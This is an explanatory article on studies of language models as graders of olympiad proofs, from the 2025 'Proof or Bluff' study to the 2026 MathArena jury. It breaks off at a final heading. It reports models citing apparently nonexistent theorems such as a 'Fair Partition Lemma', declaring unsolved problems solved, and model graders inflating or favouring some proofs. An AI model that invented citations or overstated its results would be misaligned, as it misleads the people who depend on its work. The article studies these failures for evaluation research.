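# "Proof or Bluff" and the reliability of language models as graders of mathematical proofs

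## How olympiad proofs are marked, and what experts found in March 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a yearly contest in which some of the strongest high-school students in the United States write mathematical proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used the 2025 contest to test large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They gave the six problems to eleven models, and human graders with olympiad backgrounds marked the solutions. No model earned more than 30% of the points. The team then had three language models mark the same solutions, and two of the three gave much higher scores than the human graders did.

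AI developers already use language models to mark other models' work, so it matters in practice how far a model can be trusted to judge a proof. Any answer depends on how the experts arrived at their marks, because the models' marks are compared with theirs.

### Answers and proofs

Students reach the USAMO partly through an earlier contest, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME, set by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. The USAMO has six questions spread over two days and nine hours, and the MAA describes it as an "essay/proof" examination. Each question is worth seven points, according to AoPS Wiki's *United States of America Mathematical Olympiad*, so a perfect score is 42.

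AI researchers call a test like the AIME a final-answer benchmark. It checks only the number or formula at the end and ignores the reasoning. Most mathematics benchmarks in 2025 were of this kind. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can reach the right answer by spotting a pattern or trying cases by brute force, without any real argument.

Problem 5 of the 2025 olympiad shows how a solution with the correct answer can earn few marks. The task is to find every k for which the kth powers of the entries in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to a multiple of n + 1, whatever n is. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even. This rules out every odd k. Checking a few more rows by hand suggests that every even k works, and "all even k" is the correct answer. But somebody who stops here has proved only the easy half,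 because an even k could still fail at row 1,000. This solution would get full marks on a final-answer benchmark but very few from an olympiad grader.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME in tests by Balunovic and colleagues, above the 84.4% they list for the top 1% of human entrants. On that year's USAMO, it got about a quarter of the points. Having to write proofs explains only part of that drop, because the USAMO's problems are also much harder.

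### A marking scheme at work

To mark a proof consistently, graders need a marking scheme (also called a rubric), which lists the steps that earn points and how many points each is worth. Contests usually keep their schemes private, so the graders for "Proof or Bluff" wrote their own and tried to stay close to what the real contest would reward.

Problem 1 of 2025 reads roughly as follows. Fix two positive whole numbers, k and d. Prove that once an odd number n is large enough, all the digits of nᵏ, written in base 2n, are greater than d.

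Small cases make it less forbidding. With k = 2 and n = 11, the number is 121 and the base is 22. Since 121 = 5 × 22 + 11, the digits are 5 and 11. With n = 101 they are 50 and 101. The digits grow as n grows, and the task is to prove that this happens for every power k, and for every digit. (For even n it fails: 10² in base 20 ends in a zero.)

Petrov and colleagues print the marking scheme for this problem. In the table, ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, "mod" means the remainder after division, and aᵢ is the digit in position i, counting from zero at the right.

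| Step in the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Write each digit as a formula, aᵢ = ⌊nᵏ / (2n)ⁱ⌋ mod 2n | 1 |
| Swap the order of rounding and taking the remainder, which gives an expression that is easy to bound | 3 |
| Show that aᵢ is at least ⌊n / 2ⁱ⌋ | 2 |
| Choose a large enough threshold for n, and prove that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 |

The first step earns only one point because it is little more than the definition of a digit. The swap is the key idea. After it, the digit equals the remainder of nᵏ on division by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹, divided by (2n)ⁱ and rounded down. Because n is odd, that remainder is a nonzero multiple of nⁱ⁺¹, so it is at least nⁱ⁺¹, and dividing by (2n)ⁱ leaves at least n / 2ⁱ. This bound is weakest at the leftmost possible digit, where i = k − 1, so every digit exceeds d for any odd n above 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).

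The argument covers only the first k digits, so the solution must also prove that there are no others. This takes one line (nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ), and a solution without it loses the last point.

A solution would earn one point out of seven if it contained only the digit formula, checks of twenty values of n and a claim that the pattern continues. Grading takes more judgement when a proof by induction on k never contains the digit formula, because the grader then has to work out which of its steps correspond to which lines of the marking scheme.

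### Why people want model graders

Marking proofs this carefully is slow. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a later trial, on harder mathematics, for which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs. One person involved called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Petrov and colleagues list the same difficulty among their study's limits, since a much larger test would have needed more graders over a longer time.

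A model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model asked to mark a solution. It is appealing because it can mark in minutes what takes a person days. A benchmark that keeps up with new models needs fresh marks at every release. Training needs far more, because in reinforcement learning a model produces a great many attempts and each one gets a score. The scores determine how the model changes, so if they are wrong, the model learns the wrong thing.

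The supervision of AI systems is another such place. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves, often with help from AI. A model grader is one of the simplest forms of such help. One system does the work, another assesses it, and a person relies on the assessment.

Olympiad proofs are a convenient way to test model graders, because in 2025 experts could still check the proofs themselves and catch the graders' mistakes.

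### The expert marking of the 2025 olympiad

Petrov is a doctoral student at INSAIT, a computer science and AI institute at Sofia University, in the group of his co-author Martin Vechev. The *Proof or Bluff?* team is split between INSAIT and ETH Zurich, and several of its members also built MathArena, a public project that tests language models on new contest problems soon after they appear, before they can enter training data. A comparison of the 2024 and 2025 AIME by Balunovic and colleagues supports this precaution. After allowing for how hard people had found each exam, they found that most models did 10 to 20 percentage points better than expected on the 2024 one, whose solutions had been online for longer. MathArena marks final answers with software, but it used people to mark proofs because its team judged automatic marking not yet good enough.

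The contest took place on 19 and 20 March 2025. Each of the eleven models made four attempts at each of the six problems, for a total of 264 solutions. According to the prompt, human judges would grade the answer, skipping important steps would lose marks, and merely stating the result would not be enough. Unclear instructions about the need for a full proof therefore can't explain low scores.

Four graders marked the solutions, two to a problem, after a trial run on the 2024 olympiad problems. The two graders on each problem marked independently and wrote down reasons for their marks. They worked from anonymised solutions so that a model's reputation could not influence them. However, solutions from models that the team added later were not completely anonymous, and knowing the source may have affected some of those marks.

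The version of DeepSeek-R1 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025 had the best result, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models, including OpenAI's o1-pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI's Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1, got 2.0 points or less.

Petrov and colleagues warn that six problems are too few to separate models with similar scores, so the order of the top four is weak evidence of which is best. The drop from 8.0 to 2.0 below them is harder to explain by chance. But all four were released after the contest, the May DeepSeek-R1 more than two months after, so we can be less sure that the problems were absent from their training data than we can for the bottom seven.

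Press reports from that spring give other numbers because the paper kept changing. Petrov and colleagues posted the first version on 27 March 2025, revised it three times in April, and continued revising it until September. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the earliest results, which covered six models, "dismal". The best of the models released before the contest had scored just under 5%. By the end of April, the paper's summary described Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25%, as the only model with a non-trivial score. The 30% ceiling comes from the eleven-model version, which Petrov and colleagues presented that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

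These figures are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. The lasting result of the 2025 exercise is a set of proofs, most of them wrong, that human experts marked carefully.

### How the proofs went wrong

The graders sorted the failures into errors of logic, assumption, creativity, and algebra or arithmetic. A logical error is an unjustified step in the reasoning. On Problem 2, about the roots of a polynomial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a claim for one index and then treated it as true for all of them. An error of assumption relies on something unproved or false. On Problem 4, the geometry question, o3-mini assumed, without stating it, that a certain point lies outside a circle when it does not.

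The graders used the label "creativity" for solutions that started with the wrong approach and lacked the necessary idea. In Problem 3, for example, two players, Alice and Bob, play a game, and the solver must determine who can force a win. Alice has a winning strategy, but most models argued that Bob does, so more care with the details could not have made their solutions correct.

The simplest errors were mistakes in calculation. On Problem 5, the Pascal's triangle question, DeepSeek-R1 added up the fourth powers of the entries in row 7 and got 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, so it concluded that k = 4 fails. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8.

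Some of the models' odd behavior seems to come from training on final-answer problems, which is how Petrov and colleagues interpret it. On Problem 5, QwQ, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, worked out that the answer was all even numbers. It then gave its final answer as 2 because, it said, it had to put a single answer in a box, which the prompt had not asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro once put an entire proof in the box. Other models checked a pattern on small cases and claimed that it held in general, which is often enough when only the final number is marked.

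Nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem succeeded, all by long algebraic computation rather than the geometric insight a student might look for.

The solutions also varied greatly in readability. Those from o3-mini and o1-pro were generally clear and orderly, but both models finished among the bottom seven. The models' own verdicts didn't help identify correct solutions either, because the solutions almost always included a claim that the problem was solved, whether or not it was.

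Gemini 2.5 Pro made the errors that a trusting reader would find hardest to catch. When it was stuck, it often cited theorems that do not seem to exist. On Problem 6, about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle, all four of its attempts cited works that the graders could not trace. One attempt relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma", supposedly from a 2021 paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma is nearly the statement that the problem asks for, without the condition about consecutive cupcakes, so a grader who trusted the citation would think the proof was complete.

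## When models marked the same proofs: the 2025 grading experiment

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether language models could take over the marking, using o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the April version of their paper and later adding o4-mini. All three had attempted the olympiad, so each also marked its own proofs. The experts had given o3-mini 0.9 points out of 42, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.5 and o4-mini 8.0, so none of the three could reliably solve the problems it was marking.

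### What the graders had to work with

Each grader received the problem, the proof to be marked, the experts' marking scheme, an example of a finished marking, and a correct solution that the experts had verified, so it did not need to solve the problem itself. The prompt described the model as an expert mathematician and instructed it to follow the marking scheme and "make sure that all steps of the proof are included and rigorous".

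The grader had to fill in a form with points and a reason for each step in the marking scheme. For Problem 1, it marked the digit formula, the swap, the bound and the final threshold separately. The two OpenAI models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words) to reason, so a lack of thinking time is unlikely to explain inaccurate marks.

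The grading prompt included an example marking. Petrov and colleagues print the one for Problem 1, which gives a completely correct human solution seven points out of seven. Its comments mostly repeat the wording of the marking scheme, with "correctly" added here and there. A model grading Problem 1 therefore had an example with full marks at every step, but none that showed how an expert deducts a point.

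### The marks

The April version covers eight models and two graders. These are the average totals out of 42, starting with the model that o3-mini marked highest:

| Proofs written by | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as grader | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 23.8 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6 | 19.3 | 10.1 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 19.3 | 14.9 | 2.0 |
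| o1-pro | 19.3 | 21.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| Grok 3 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave five of the eight models totals between 19.0 and 19.6, although the experts' totals for those five ranged from 0.9 to 10.1. It gave its highest total to QwQ, which the experts had ranked near the bottom.

The final version has eleven models and a third grader. The means and rank correlations below are calculations from its table.

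| Grader | Experts' total for this model's proofs | Its own total for them | Its mean total over all eleven models | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 | about 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 17.5 | about 0.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 9.4 | about 0.4 |

The experts gave the same eleven models a mean score of 4.6. On average, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about four times as many points as the experts, and o4-mini gave about twice as many.

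Petrov and colleagues also report that the graders raised scores by a factor of up to 22. This figure comes from o3-mini's marking of its own proofs, which it gave 19.5 points and the experts gave 0.9. The ratio is very unstable because the experts' score is so low, and one more point from them would have cut it to about 10. The experts gave 12.6 points to the proofs by the May version of DeepSeek-R1, and o3-mini's score for those was only 1.5 times as high.

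A safer measure of inflation is the model grader's score minus the expert score for the same proofs. Averaged over the eleven models whose proofs were graded, inflation was 14.1 points out of 42 with o3-mini as the grader, 12.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.8 with o4-mini. That is about 2.4, 2.2 and 0.8 points per seven-point problem.

The graders did not put the models in the right order, as they would have if they had only added the same amount to every total. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated, as they were for o3-mini and the experts.

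That comparison is a little unfair because the experts gave seven of the eleven models between 0.9 and 2.0 points, and the order within that group means very little. A fairer test is whether the graders could tell the four better models from the other seven. The experts gave the top four 10.0 points on average and the rest 1.5. Judging by the two versions' tables together, o3-mini gave the top four just under 20 and the rest about 18, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the two groups just under 20 and about 16. The largest difference in the experts' results was therefore barely visible in o3-mini's scores.

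### Did the graders favour OpenAI's models?

A grader shows self-preference if it favours its own output over equally good output from others. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, this was still a known bias of model graders in 2026. It probably doesn't explain why o3-mini gave itself 19.5 points for proofs worth 0.9, because o3-mini was just as generous to other models. It overmarked its own proofs by 18.6 points, o1-pro's by 18.1 and QwQ's by 22.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overmarked its own by 16.9 and o1-pro's by 19.8.

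Petrov and colleagues tested for a broader bias, towards models made by OpenAI. They subtracted the expert mark from the grader's mark for every solution, then compared the average difference for the four OpenAI models with the average for the other seven. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, they used a permutation test. They randomly shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" among the solutions 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. A real gap larger than 95% of the shuffled ones would be hard to explain by chance.

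The paper reports a bias towards OpenAI's models of 41.3% for o4-mini, 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −3.7% for o3-mini. These numbers do not fit the formula in its appendix, which divides the gap that 95% of random shuffles stay below by the grader's average mark. That formula gives a threshold for gaps due to chance, not a measure of bias. Its result should not be negative, because gaps from random shuffles scatter around zero and the 95% point lies above zero.

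The raw gaps, recalculated from the table, are about 60% of the average mark for o4-mini, 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10% for o3-mini. The reported figures would follow if Petrov and colleagues had subtracted a chance threshold of 14% to 19% from each raw gap, but "Proof or Bluff" does not describe doing so. On this reading, o4-mini clearly favoured OpenAI's proofs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured them slightly more than chance would explain, and o3-mini's gap was within the range chance would explain.

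Even then, the evidence is weaker than the total of 264 solutions suggests. The shuffles treat every solution as independent, but the 96 OpenAI solutions come from four models, each with its own writing style. If graders happen to give one model's style higher marks, all 24 of its solutions benefit. The test therefore probably underestimates how large a difference could arise by chance.

The experts' averages for the two groups were close (4.8 for OpenAI's models and 4.5 for the others), so differences in quality do not explain the gap. For o4-mini, a raw gap of 60% means it overmarked OpenAI's models by roughly 8 points out of 42 and the others by roughly 3. It overmarked its own proofs by 7.9, no more than those of OpenAI's other models.

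One possible reason is that models from the same company share a style and reward it when grading. Another is that OpenAI's proofs were easier to read. The human graders had singled out o3-mini and o1-pro for clear, orderly solutions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a grader from another company, gave its highest mark in the April table to o1-pro. That fits the second reason better, but the experiment did not control for clarity, which would have required something like rewriting all the proofs in a common style and marking them again.

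### Why the marks were so high

Petrov and colleagues observed that the graders often awarded points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. In the April version, they also suggest that presentation affected the marks. Grok 3 and Flash Thinking often put several solutions into one answer or set them out chaotically, which may have confused the graders and lowered the two models' marks, while QwQ's simpler attempts were easier to follow.

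The explanation for QwQ is shaky. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrov and colleagues write that QwQ and Flash Thinking both frequently gave "chaotic and barely interpretable" answers. Yet o3-mini gave one of them the highest total of any model and the other the lowest, so messiness alone can't explain both scores.

A more serious difficulty is that nearly all the proofs had failed. In the April version, only one of the nearly 175 solutions from models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro earned full marks. When the right mark is zero, a grader can err only by marking too high. A grader that picked each mark from 0 to 7 at random would average 21 points out of 42, not far above o3-mini's 18.7. High totals on such proofs could therefore come from confusion as well as leniency.

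A later experiment on the same six problems helps to separate the two. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions, chose a target mark at random for each, and planted errors to lower the proof to that mark. This gave them 48 solutions with marks spread over the scale, so a confused grader could mark too high or too low. They also used MathArena's marking schemes and grading prompt template.

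Three of the four newer models that Ospanov and colleagues compared in detail still gave too many points. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many per problem, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Kimi K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Each model remained generous or strict when the researchers switched to two other prompt templates.

All of these solutions were adapted from the reference proofs, so differences in clarity between authors cannot have caused the excess. But the planted errors were meant to be subtle, and a correct proof with an error inserted may fool a grader more easily than a bad proof written from scratch. All four models' marks matched the expert marks less closely than two experts' marks matched each other.

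The example marking with full marks is also suspect, since it may have acted as an anchor. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues tested something similar on general writing and question-answering tasks marked from 1 to 5. When they added a reference answer labelled with the top score, 35% to 49% of the marks changed, depending on the grader and the test set.

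The change was mostly an improvement, though. Graders generally came closest to human marks when they had a top-scoring reference answer. Reference answers labelled 1 to 4 did more harm, because several graders then tended to give scores close to the label. This is indirect evidence at best, since a scored reference answer differs from a filled-in marking form, and the tasks did not include mathematical proofs.

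Evidence from proofs points to the verified solution as part of the cause. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts mark 435 model-written proofs from six competitions, and then varied what six model graders got to see. They included o4-mini, whose average inflation per seven-point problem was:

| Material given to o4-mini | Average inflation |
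|---|---|
| Marking scheme only | 0.31 |
| Marking scheme and reference solution | 0.76 |
| Reference solution only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 1.57 |

All six graders gave higher marks when they had both the reference solution and the marking scheme than when they had the scheme alone. Perhaps seeing a correct proof makes it easier to credit a bad one with steps it lacks, although Ma and colleagues did not test that explanation. Every grader inflated marks most when it had neither document.

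When o4-mini graded with both documents but no example marking, it inflated marks by 0.76 points per problem, close to the 0.8 calculated from the olympiad experiment. This suggests that the example marking was not the main reason o4-mini gave high marks, though the two sets of proofs differ and the match may be partly luck. There is no such check for o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both inflated marks by much more.

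Not every model overmarked under these conditions. OpenAI's o3, given both documents, had an average inflation of almost exactly zero. It was still off by about one point on a typical proof, but its errors went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. The results from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore don't represent all the models available in 2025.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected 385 solutions to the 2025 USAMO and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from MathArena, and discarded most of those with a mark of zero to balance the set. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the errors in each proof and then mark it from 0 to 7. The model had no marking scheme, reference solution or example marking, yet it overmarked the proofs that the experts had placed between 0 and 4, so overmarking can occur without a perfect example. Only 32%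 of Gemini's marks were within a point of the experts', compared with 56% if every proof had been given the most common mark.

Overmarking of failed proofs has also appeared with other graders, other prompts and proofs of more varied quality, and it is the best-supported result of the 2025 experiment. The evidence for a bias towards OpenAI is much weaker, and the factor of 22 is so large mainly because the divisor is close to zero.

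Mahdavi and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate on proofs that the experts had given five points or more. They concluded that it would have done well if it only had to judge whether each proof was correct. It struggled to decide how much credit an incomplete proof deserved, which is hard for a grader that cannot finish the argument itself. The graders in the 2025 olympiad experiment had so few correct proofs to mark that the results give little evidence of whether they could recognise one.

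## Two later tests: the Open Proof Corpus in 2025 and the USAMO jury in 2026

Researchers need many correct proofs to test whether a model grader can recognise one. A few months after the 2025 olympiad, several members of the "Proof or Bluff" team built a suitable collection, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). It contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, and 43% of the proofs are correct.

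### How experts labelled the corpus

Thirteen expert graders marked the proofs in four weeks. Each had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of a national selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect instead of giving it points. The guidelines counted a proof as correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven, so a proof with a small error that a reader could easily fix could still pass. A proof failed if it relied on a pattern without proving it, skipped heavy algebra, or called a step trivial when it was not obvious. It also failed if it cited a theorem that a grader could not quickly find online, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done with its "Fair Partition Lemma".

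After the experts had marked several hundred proofs, the team began showing them a summary of each proof by o4-mini, which listed up to four possible flaws but gave no verdict. The experts said this made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have biased their labels towards o4-mini's assessments, so the team compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the experts' labels before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

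Two experts marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these, which gives an estimate of how often a single expert is wrong. If each expert mislabels a proof with probability p, independently of the other, the probability that they agree is (1 − p)² + p², since they are either both right or both wrong. Setting this equal to 0.904, the smaller solution is p ≈ 0.05, so each expert would mislabel about one proof in twenty.

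The assumption of independence probably makes this estimate too low. Most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error, and an error that one expert overlooks is likely to be hard for the other to spot too. When both miss it, they agree, and the formula counts most such agreements as correct labels.

### How often the models agreed with the experts

Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 292 proofs and asked models to label them. Each grader saw the problem, the proof and the experts' definition of "correct", but no marking scheme or reference solution. The table gives judging accuracy, the share of proofs on which the grader's verdict matched the expert label. The last column gives the accuracy of each model's majority verdict after it judged every proof five times.

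| Grader | One pass | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The paper first appeared in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The team added GPT-5 in a later version, but only as a grader, so it wrote none of the proofs.

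Of the 292 proofs, 36% were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would score 64%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below that, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about seven percentage points above it.

GPT-5 was about as accurate as a second expert. Since the labels contain errors, even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them. The expert figure comes from a different sample of proofs, and each figure has a margin of error of around three percentage points, so the results can't show which is more accurate.

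Taking a majority vote over five passes reduced GPT-5's error rate only from 10.7% to 9.2%. If the mistakes had been independent across passes, the vote would have reduced it to about 1%. Some of the remaining disagreements with the experts must be the experts' own mistakes, which voting can't remove, but GPT-5 probably also made many of the same mistakes on every pass.

The accuracy figures count wrong proofs accepted and correct proofs rejected together. In one pass, GPT-5 disagreed with the experts on about 31 proofs. Depending on how many of these were wrong proofs that it accepted, it could have accepted anywhere from none to about one in six of the wrong proofs.

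### Why the results looked so much better

Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to contradict the high marks that model graders gave in "Proof or Bluff". They point out that the earlier study covered few problems, used older models and asked for marks on a scale, which is harder than judging a proof correct or incorrect. They also worked hard to write clear prompts.

The change of task may explain much of the difference. Even o3-mini's inflated marks in the olympiad experiment averaged only 3.1 points per problem, below the five needed to count as correct in the corpus. A grader can give a failed proof two or three undeserved points and still correctly reject it.

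Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because the same model, o4-mini, inflated marks in the first study and graded correctly about 84% of the time in the second. But the choice of model clearly matters, since Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored low.

The problems were also easier on average. The corpus includes national contests such as the Irish olympiad, where the best model solved 92% of the problems, as well as the IMO shortlist, where the best model solved 18%. The effect of the prompts is harder to judge without a trial of the old and new prompts on the same proofs.

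### Their own proofs, reference solutions and university mathematics

Dekoninck and colleagues also compared how well four models judged their own proofs and each other's. Three were least accurate on their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.4% and o4-mini 81.3%, while each averaged roughly 85% on proofs by the other models. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, did no worse on its own proofs than on the others'.

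Each of these figures has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so o4-mini's small drop could be chance, but o3's is harder to explain that way. o3's drop could occur even if it doesn't favour its own work, because a model that wrote a false step after judging it correct may well judge it correct again when marking the proof.

The team then gave eight graders the official solution as well, mainly to check whether a model trained on the solution would have an advantage. The effect was small, and none of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely changed for GPT-5 and rose by 4.7 points for the small model R1-Qwen3-8B.

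Reference solutions seem to matter more in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026). When given a reference solution, the best cheap graders were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at pass-or-fail grading, for a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In an earlier comparison, cheap graders were about 10% less accurate than the leading models. The proposed explanation is that the reference does work the grader would otherwise have to do.

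The two findings are compatible if a reference solution mainly helps weaker graders. The corpus results point in that direction, since GPT-5 gained nothing from the solution and the small model gained the most. With the solution, the small model was still 13.6 percentage points behind GPT-5, compared with 18.6 without it.

Most problems in the corpus come from high-school contests, and some graders did worse on harder problems. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, o4-mini stayed at 83.8%, but GPT-5 fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.9%. Correct proofs were common on the Putnam problems, which makes these scores less impressive. About 83% of the proofs Gemini wrote were correct, so a grader that accepted all of them would have been right about 83% of the time.

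Leniency also persists at university level. *QEDBench* (2026) compared model graders with experts on proofs from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, using more than 1,000 hours of human marking. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gave significantly inflated scores. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores by up to twice as much.

### A jury for the 2026 olympiad

MathArena continued to rely on people for the proof contests it covered in the second half of 2025. Its own experts marked one, and official contest graders marked the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary. For the USAMO in March 2026, it had models do the first round of marking. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the procedure:

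1. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drafted a marking scheme for each problem, using the problem statement and several reference solutions.
2. The team revised most of the drafts substantially by hand.
3. Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format, with instructions to leave the mathematics unchanged. The team checked that it followed them reliably.
4. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the proof, and could run code to check calculations.
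5. If the three marks were within one point of each other, the lowest became the jury's mark. Otherwise each grader saw all three evaluations and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted.
6. The team reviewed every solution by hand and settled the final mark.

Marks of 5, 6 and 6 would give a jury mark of 5, while marks of 2, 6 and 7 would lead to a second round. A bug set the maximum gap between the highest and lowest marks at two points instead of one, so a proof with marks of 4, 5 and 6 received a 4 without a second round.

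Writing the marking schemes took more human work than the team expected. Some of Gemini's drafts were so rigid that they ruled out slight variations on a valid approach. Even after revision, small wording problems often misled the graders and caused much of the disagreement between the jury and the human reviewers.

Rewriting the proofs added a control that the 2025 experiment lacked. The human reviewers consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models, and a common format makes a grader less likely to give mathematical credit for clear writing. But the rewriting also meant that Gemini graded text it had partly written, whichever model the proof came from, and this might have made its grading more lenient for all the models.

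The team kept the lowest mark because, in its experience, model graders tend to be too generous. This correction is crude, since the lowest of the three marks would usually be too low if the graders were equally likely to mark too high or too low.

### What the three graders gave each other

*Beyond Benchmarks* compares the final marks with those of the jury and of each grader alone, for proofs by the same three models:

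| Proofs written by | Final mark after human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Each model made four attempts at each problem, so a perfect total was 168 points and one point was worth about 0.6%. The jury and GPT-5.4 were each within one point of every model's final total. Unlike o3-mini in 2025, all three graders put the models in the right order, although the large gaps between the models made that fairly easy.

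Gemini gave its own proofs 19 points too many, and Opus gave its own 20 too many. Gemini gave Opus's proofs 32 points too many, so its inflated scores don't look like simple self-preference.

The comparison should also account for how many points each model's proofs had lost, because a lenient grader can restore more points when the proofs are weak. Opus restored about 22% of the points its own proofs had lost and about 23% of those Gemini's had lost, so it shows no sign of favouring itself. Gemini restored 44% of the points its own proofs had lost and 36% of those Opus's had lost. That could reflect a mild preference for its own work, but general leniency explains most of the extra credit it gave itself.

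An experiment with a different source of marks supports this reading. Gemini's 32 extra points for Opus average 1.3 per solution, close to the 1.4 that Ospanov and colleagues measured for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro on proofs with planted errors.

### Was the automated marking "highly accurate"?

*Beyond Benchmarks* calls the automated marking "highly accurate" because the jury's mark matched the final mark for almost all solutions. However, the final marks were not independent of the jury, because the 2026 reviewers started from solutions that it had already marked and could read the graders' explanations. The experts in 2025 had worked without seeing any model's opinion.

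The reviewer only had to confirm a gap that a grader had pointed out, but if all three graders had missed it, the reviewer had to find it unaided, with three explanations suggesting that the step was fine. The high agreement therefore shows that reviewers seldom saw a reason to change a mark. To measure the jury's accuracy more directly, other experts would have to mark a sample of the solutions without seeing the jury's grading.

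The evidence is weakest for the two geometry problems, which were worth a third of the points. Many models solved them with pages of algebra that were impractical to check line by line. The reviewers assumed that the jury had collectively found every flaw in these solutions, and checked mainly whether it had penalised the same flaw consistently. If all three graders missed an error, the solution would have kept its points and the graders would have been counted as agreeing.

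The close match between GPT-5.4's marks and the final marks has the same weakness. The jury's mark was the lowest of its three graders' marks, and the other two graders tended to be generous, so the mark that reviewers confirmed or changed was probably often GPT-5.4's.

Still, the reviewers rejected dozens of points that Gemini had awarded, even though they could read its reasons for awarding them. A jury with a carefully edited marking scheme and a strict grader among its members probably does far better than the single graders of 2025. How many errors it misses is still unknown, and *Beyond Benchmarks* itself calls human evaluation the most reliable method for proof contests.

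### Panel marking at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

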